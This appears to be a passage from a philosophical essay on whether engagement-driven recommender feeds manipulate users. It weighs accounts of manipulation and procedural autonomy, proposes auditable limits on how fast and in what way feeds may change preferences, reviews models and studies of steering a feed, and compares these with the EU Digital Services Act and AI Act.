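Recommenders are often opaque, but people worried about hidden influence long before recommenders existed. Susser and colleagues recall that Vance Packard, in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), accused advertisers of using psychology to exploit people's hidden weaknesses. An editor's reasons for choosing a story may be as obscure to readers as a recommender's ranking. However, anyone can buy the newspaper and see what its readers see, whereas researchers have needed browser extensions and bots to find out what feeds show. Yet a recommender is easier for its company to examine than an editor's judgment, because the company can change one weight, rerun the ranking and compare the results. An editor can only guess what they would have printed if they had cared less about sales. Much of a feed's opacity therefore results from the company's decisions about what to disclose.

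Finally, a few systems reach very many people. So did national broadcasters when there were only a few channels, but most human influence comes from many sources that don't act together. Suppose 1,000 local editors with equal numbers of readers each shift their readers' opinions by one point, in random directions. Most of the shifts will cancel out, and the average opinion will typically move by only about 0.03 points. If one system shifts all the readers by one point in the same direction, the average also moves by one point. A personalised feed may push users in different directions, but it ranks posts for all of them by the same formula, so the effects of a bias in the formula may not cancel out.

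A recommender's influence matters even if no individual has much to complain about. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) consider three objections to automated influence, based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation. They argue that each objection has more force when it concerns the structure of society than how a system treats one person. A small shift in the average user's opinions might do her no harm but still give whoever controls the recommender a great deal of power.

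### Hidden influence and careless influence

These differences can make a feed more powerful than a human curator, or harder to check, but they don't by themselves show that the feed wrongs its users. A teacher who understood every pupil perfectly and could reach millions of them might be good for them. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation to find out what is wrong with some kinds of influence.

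Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand her decision. This gives them an answer to the argument that a recommender's influence isn't special because all curation shapes preferences. We are influenced all the time, but we don't feel constantly manipulated, because we can usually recognise the influences and take them into account. A doctor who advertises on a health website is probably not manipulating anyone, but a psychiatrist would be if his advertisements appeared only to people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when they felt worst.

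An engagement-trained feed meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. The midnight viewer knows an app selects her clips, but she can't easily find out why it chose a particular clip, or what a year of such choices has done to her taste. If the app shows her clips she can't resist when she is tired, it takes advantage of a weakness, though perhaps nobody intended that. The definition applies more easily to a company that knows about the weakness and decides to keep exploiting it.

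Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still ends up more resentful of the media and the left. If manipulation had to be hidden, this would stop counting as manipulation once she saw through it, even if everyone else behaved exactly as before. Klenk thinks that requiring manipulation to be hidden puts too much responsibility on victims and encourages governments to educate users when they should be regulating manipulators.

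On Klenk's account, manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates a person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this indifference instead of carelessness and no longer requires that anyone intend the influence. The influence only needs to have a function, such as keeping users engaged, and to use a method that wasn't chosen to reveal reasons. His example is YouTube's "watch next" system, which selects videos to achieve a goal without considering whether they show the user any reason to watch.

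The two accounts give different results in several cases:

| Case | Hidden influence | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher explains why she loves a poem | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| A cafeteria puts fruit at eye level because people then take more | Plausibly manipulative | Manipulative |
| A site shows items at random, with no aim of influencing anyone | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
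| A feed maximises engagement, and its users don't understand how | Manipulative if someone intends to exploit their weaknesses | Manipulative |
| A feed maximises engagement, and a user sees through it | Not manipulative towards her | Manipulative |

On both accounts, a random feed can change people's tastes without manipulating them. So the deflationary argument is right that all orderings influence people, but it doesn't follow that they are morally alike.

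Klenk's account is broad, however. It counts a recommendation as manipulative even if the user has an excellent reason to follow it, so long as the system would have chosen it even if she had no such reason. On this account, the app manipulates the midnight viewer if it shows her a superb history series solely because she is likely to keep watching. A tabloid editor who chooses stories only by their effect on sales is also manipulative, and so are many sellers. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. For example, parents often influence small children without giving them reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. But he admits that the definition could become too broad. A defender of feeds can also accept the label and ask what is wrong with this particular kind of manipulation.

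Susser and colleagues think manipulation is wrong because it harms a person's autonomy, her capacity to make decisions that are meaningfully her own. They think it does this harm even when it helps her, though the benefit may sometimes justify it. Someone who had fought a bad habit all her life would be glad if it suddenly vanished, but she might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They think researchers would have to test whether online manipulation reduces autonomy rather than settle it by definition.

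### No untouched preferences

If the deflationary argument is sound, a user who says only that her feed has changed her tastes hasn't given a reason to object, because her sister has changed them too. The user would have to add, for instance, that the company concealed what it was doing, that it didn't care whether she had any reason to want what it taught her to want, or that she is worse off.

By the same argument, companies can't use the common defence that their recommenders merely give people what they want, because the recommenders helped form those wants. Nor can companies find out what people "really" want by removing this influence, since some other influence would take its place.

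Some models of recommenders nevertheless assume that people have preferences of this kind. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) describes users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their "innate preferences". It draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological idea that people's opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change, so users who consume less recommended content should drift back to where they started. People may well have tastes they tend to return to, but those tastes came from families, schools and earlier feeds. If the midnight viewer gave up the app for a year and went back to reading history, she would be returning to something her teacher had taught her to like.

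Engineers can still compare the effects of two feeds, but the comparison can't show which group of users has kept its true tastes. Anyone who treats one feed as the baseline therefore has to give a reason for preferring the tastes it produces or the way it influences users.

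## Can conditions on how preferences form replace preferences as the target?

Any feed would affect the midnight viewer's tastes, but she can still object to how it does so. A teacher who explains why history is worth reading and an app that influences her when she is tired might leave her with equally strong tastes, yet she may be glad of the teacher's influence and resent the app's. Perhaps engineers could set conditions on how a feed may form preferences instead of trying to decide which preferences to satisfy.

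This idea resembles procedural accounts of autonomy in philosophy, on which a preference is a person's own if she formed it in the right way, whatever it is a preference for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts these accounts with ones that also require "substantive independence". With that added requirement, someone who lives under another person's command isn't autonomous even if she freely chose to live that way.

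### Dworkin, Christman and Mele

Gerald Dworkin began with a view close to Frankfurt's, that a person is autonomous when she identifies with the desires that move her. But he saw that other people could produce this identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quotes him denying that a man is autonomous if others have influenced him so decisively that we are "not prepared to think of it as his own choice". Dworkin therefore added a condition of procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, this condition requires critical reflection to be free from manipulation, coercion, internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, and unacceptable social conditioning.

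This is hard to spell out. Schools and cults both condition children, and we can't tell from the word "unacceptable" which kinds of conditioning to rule out. The earlier wording is circular because it relies on whether a choice is the man's own, which is what we wanted the condition to settle.

Under John Christman's test, a person acts autonomously on a desire only if she wouldn't reject it after reflecting, in a minimally rational way, on how she came to have it. Suppose the midnight viewer learns that her taste for clips grew because the app kept offering them when she was too tired to resist. If she would then disown the taste, it fails the test. But she might dislike the app's method and still keep the taste, just as someone might still love opera after learning that her love of it began with a misleading advertisement.

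Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), shows why a preference's history might matter. Ann is a philosopher who has made herself extremely hard-working. Beth is a more relaxed colleague until her dean has her brainwashed overnight into sharing Ann's values. Both women now endorse their work wholeheartedly, and their present desires don't differ in any relevant way. Mele thinks Beth isn't autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life and gave her no chance to weigh or resist the new values.

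A feed seldom bypasses a viewer's judgement this completely, since she sees each clip and may dislike it. But a taste that grows through repetition alone, as in the mere-exposure experiments, depends little on her judgement. It falls somewhere between Beth's case and a lesson from a good teacher.

Any workable test has to tolerate a good deal of outside influence on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, and most adults have tastes that advertising or repetition helped to form. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who runs her own life but can't give up cigarettes. Likewise, someone can object that a feed undermines a user's autonomy in one respect without claiming that the user lacks autonomy in general.

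### Five requirements and one feed

These accounts suggest requirements that an auditor could check. The viewer can't reflect on how a taste arose without knowing why items appear in her feed, so the company has to disclose this. Dworkin's condition rules out manipulation, so the company can't exploit weaknesses it knows about. To revise a taste, the viewer needs varied items and a way to redirect or reset the feed. If her tastes change slowly, she also has time to notice and object.

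The table applies these requirements to the midnight viewer's app. The measurements and pass marks are invented.

| Requirement | Measurement | Pass mark | Her feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose why items appear | Delete the stated reason from her records, rank again, and count how often the item drops | 90% of items | 93% |
| Don't exploit known weaknesses | Share of clips she rates at two stars or lower at midnight, minus the share when the clock is set to 3 p.m. | At most 5 points | 25 points |
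| Offer a varied range | Effective number of subjects, 1/Σp² | At least 3 | 1.9 |
| Let her redirect the feed | Days for which the feed keeps to her request for more history | At least 30 | 9 |
| Limit the speed of change | Monthly change in choices from a fixed menu, compared with similar users on a baseline feed | At most 2 points | 1.5 |

In the third row, p is each subject's share of the feed. A feed split equally among four subjects would score 4. Her feed is 70 per cent clips and 10 per cent each of history, music and sport, so it scores 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or 1.9.

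The feed meets the disclosure condition, but this achieves little. "You watched similar clips" may be a true explanation of every item without showing her how a year of clips has changed her taste. To show that, the company would also have to give her the result in the last row, which is an average over many users and may not describe her.

The second measurement counts only clips that she rates badly, because many people want something lighter at night and there is nothing wrong with a feed that supplies it. If the system can also infer tiredness from the way she scrolls, the auditor has to disguise that signal as well as reset the clock.

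A reset button needs its own test, such as checking whether her feed afterwards resembles a new user's. If the button erases her viewing history but keeps the accounts she follows, much of the old feed may come back. In the experiment on X, the accounts people followed continued to affect what they saw in the chronological feed.

The auditor could then apply Christman's test by showing her the findings and asking whether she still wants the taste. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, contains a rubric for a related purpose. Raters record that a chatbot distorted a user's values only if she connects her regret to something the chatbot said or did. Regretting an action isn't enough, nor is a change of mind she credits to her therapist. One sign of distortion is that she later describes feeling "talked into" a moral position.

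This strictness prevents raters from blaming the chatbot for every regret. But Christman's test concerns preferences that people would reject if they knew how they had acquired them. Most users of a feed never find out, so counting the regrets they express would miss these preferences.

### Legitimate change and a limit on drift

Nora Ammann applies the same procedural idea to AI systems in general. The argument starts from the premise that human values are malleable (Ammann 2023, *Premise one*). *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the overview of the series, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, especially on how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it.

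One of Ammann's examples is a person who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender shows them many videos about it. This person didn't set out to learn about jazz, as someone who suspected there was more to it might, but they could have stopped watching, unlike someone indoctrinated by a cult. Ammann considers the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. That is probably right, but many of the changes a feed causes will be similarly unclear.

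Kanwal and Tran go further towards something an engineer could calculate. Their Constructive Alignment treats changes in preferences as something to govern, since they regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. They call their five limits "meta-preferences", and the one on influence compares the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

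Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where d is a measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

B is a budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but Δ(t) is the entire gap at time t, not its growth since the previous step. Suppose two feeds both raise a user's taste for clips to 12 points above the baseline within six months.

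| Feed | Gap in months 1 to 6 | Sum | Largest monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 42 | 2 |
| Sudden | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 12 | 12 |

When δ is 12, both feeds satisfy the second inequality, and the sudden one uses far less of the budget. An engineer who wants to limit speed should cap the quantity in the last column instead.

The formula also compares averages, so it can miss large effects. If a feed is equally likely to move someone 20 points to the left or 20 to the right, her expected position doesn't change and Δ is zero. The formula does register a feed that holds someone back. If her interest in history would have grown from 40 to 60 on the baseline feed and the ranked feed keeps it at 40, the gap is 20. This covers the second half of Ammann's concern if the baseline is good.

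Kanwal and Tran accept that the choice of baseline is a value judgement. They suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system. They also acknowledge that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination, because that person may need help to change course.

Two of their other limits would need similar care. A feed could satisfy "inner coherence", the limit on inner conflict, by getting the midnight viewer to stop caring about history. "Epistemic integrity", the limit on false beliefs, requires that the expected error never increase in any belief that affects her preferences. Read literally, this would forbid a documentary likely to correct nine of her false beliefs and introduce a new one.

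### How far ahead a user must plan

Users can already influence a feed by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyzes when this is worth the effort, using the deliberate and impulsive selves from Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

A system can offer two kinds of item, clips and history. Clips hold everyone's attention for longer, but some users get more value from history. The system is designed to maximize engagement, and it estimates each user's type from her responses. If enough users prefer history and would refuse clips, it offers history from the start. If most users are happy with clips, it offers clips, and a user who prefers history has to refuse one to reveal her type.

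Suppose a history video is worth 5 to her and a clip 4. Refusing the first clip costs her 4, and each later item is then worth 1 more than it would have been, so the refusal repays its cost by the fifth item. In general, she gains from refusing only if her planning horizon, in items, exceeds

r(history) / (r(history) − r(clip))

where r is the value of an item to her. With a shorter horizon she watches the clips, and the system goes on supplying them.

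Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and brings no direct benefit. A user who presses it identifies herself, so she has to refuse only some clips instead of all of them. If clips hold her for twice as long as history videos, the system will recommend clips over history unless she accepts fewer than half of them. The table assumes this ratio, a history video worth 5, and a loss of 0.1 for each press.

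| Value of a clip to her | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 items | 1.4 items |
| 4 | 5 items | 3.1 items |
| 4.5 | 10 items | 5.7 items |

The button helps less when clips hold her attention for longer. If a clip worth 4 held her ten times as long as a history video, she would have to refuse at least nine clips in ten, and the button would reduce the horizon only from 5 items to 4.7.

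Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the system knows how each type of user behaves, and that interests stay fixed during a session. If interests can shift during a session, the delay itself could make steering harder. For example, if the clips she watched in the meantime lowered the value of history from 5 to 4.5, she would need to plan 9 items ahead instead of 5. A user can therefore be able to redirect a feed in principle but be too tired to plan that far ahead.

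### Instructions in plain language

Telling the feed what to change would be easier. Some experimental recommenders keep a written description of each user's tastes, which she can edit. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits to such profiles change film recommendations as intended.

In one experiment, a language model wrote profiles from people's past ratings, and the researchers then added a sentence requesting more or less of something. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as whether a dog dies. For each request and user, the system ranked 100 films, half of which had the requested feature. Requests for more worked on average for 89 of the 94 features, and requests for less worked for 76.

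The effects were small. The chance that a film with the feature ranked above one without it rose by 4.8 percentage points after a request for more and fell by 2.7 after a request for less. For films in which a dog dies, it fell by only about 0.1. A faster ranking method, which measures how similar a profile is to each film's description, moved films up when the profile included a request for fewer of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a subject, even to reject it, makes the profile more similar to films about it.

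Part of the problem was that the language model lacked information about which films had the feature. When the researchers supplied it, the effect of asking for less of the feature grew from 2.7 points to 16.8. A company could therefore improve this control by labelling its catalogue better, which matters most to people trying to avoid something.

Users didn't make these edits themselves, and the experiment didn't test whether the effects last. It also excluded requests about the user's own habits, such as a request not to encourage her to watch more than two films a week. The results are evidence about whether a feed responds to an instruction, but not about whether it would pass the 30-day test in the table.

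Companies have begun to offer similar controls. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lists the short-video topics the company thinks a user likes and lets her ask for more or less of each. This makes it easier for users to redirect their feeds, but some may accept a wrong description of their tastes, as the Swedish voters accepted wrong descriptions of their politics.

### What European law requires

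EU law already imposes some of these requirements. Since February 2024, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has required online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. Where there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them easily from the ranked feed.

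Article 38 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. The requirement has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023.

These duties are modest compared with the five requirements. A company can describe its general criteria without explaining why a particular clip appeared. A feed without profiling lets the viewer avoid personalisation, but it might show her whatever is most popular in her country, which may be more clips. Neither article limits how fast a feed may change its users.

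Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the philosophers' concerns. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It probably would not cover a recommender that gradually increases a user's taste for clips over a year, because it is hard to identify a specific decision or a significant harm that results.

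### Induced approval and hidden values

A feed can induce people to approve of its methods, just as it can induce wishes about change. After a year, the midnight viewer might regard the late-night clips as a thoughtful service, and her taste would then pass Christman's test. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies to such objections that procedural accounts set stringent conditions, and that endorsement doesn't count if it is given in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection.

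This reply deals with brainwashing better than with feeds, which leave people free to reflect but supply many of the examples they draw on when they do. The requirements in the table are less vulnerable to this problem because most of them don't depend on the user's approval of the feed. For example, if an auditor deletes the stated reason for a clip and reruns the ranking, the result is the same whether or not the user likes the app.

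Another objection is that the conditions seem neutral but bring in values. Suppose a devout user wants to see only religious videos that her teachers have approved. Her feed would score 1 for variety and fail. Yet the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Dworkin's account, any values are compatible with autonomy if a person accepts them on her own. If the auditor insists on variety anyway, the requirement begins to favour people with broad interests.

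Some philosophers accept that autonomy involves a few values, provided that reasonable people with different outlooks could share them. A requirement that users can find alternatives is easier to defend on this basis than a requirement that they see them. An auditor could measure how many taps it takes to reach other subjects and ignore what the feed shows by default. This test would respect the devout user but do less for people whose wants have adapted to a narrow feed, since they may never think to look.

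### Conditions without a ranking

Even if everyone accepted the conditions, they would not determine what to show first. Suppose three slates meet all five requirements. One would get the most clicks, another would get the highest ratings, and the third is closest to what the viewer wanted on Sunday afternoon. The requirements provide no way to choose among them. Kanwal and Tran's system has a target, the person's estimated well-being, but the estimate has to come from her behaviour, feedback and language.

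The choice of target also affects how a system behaves within the limits. If a stronger taste for clips brings in more clicks, and the rules allow that taste to move up to 2 points a month from the baseline, a system that maximises clicks over a long horizon would get more of them by using the full allowance. If it did, the viewer's taste would be 24 points from the baseline after a year, even though the feed had met the speed limit every month.
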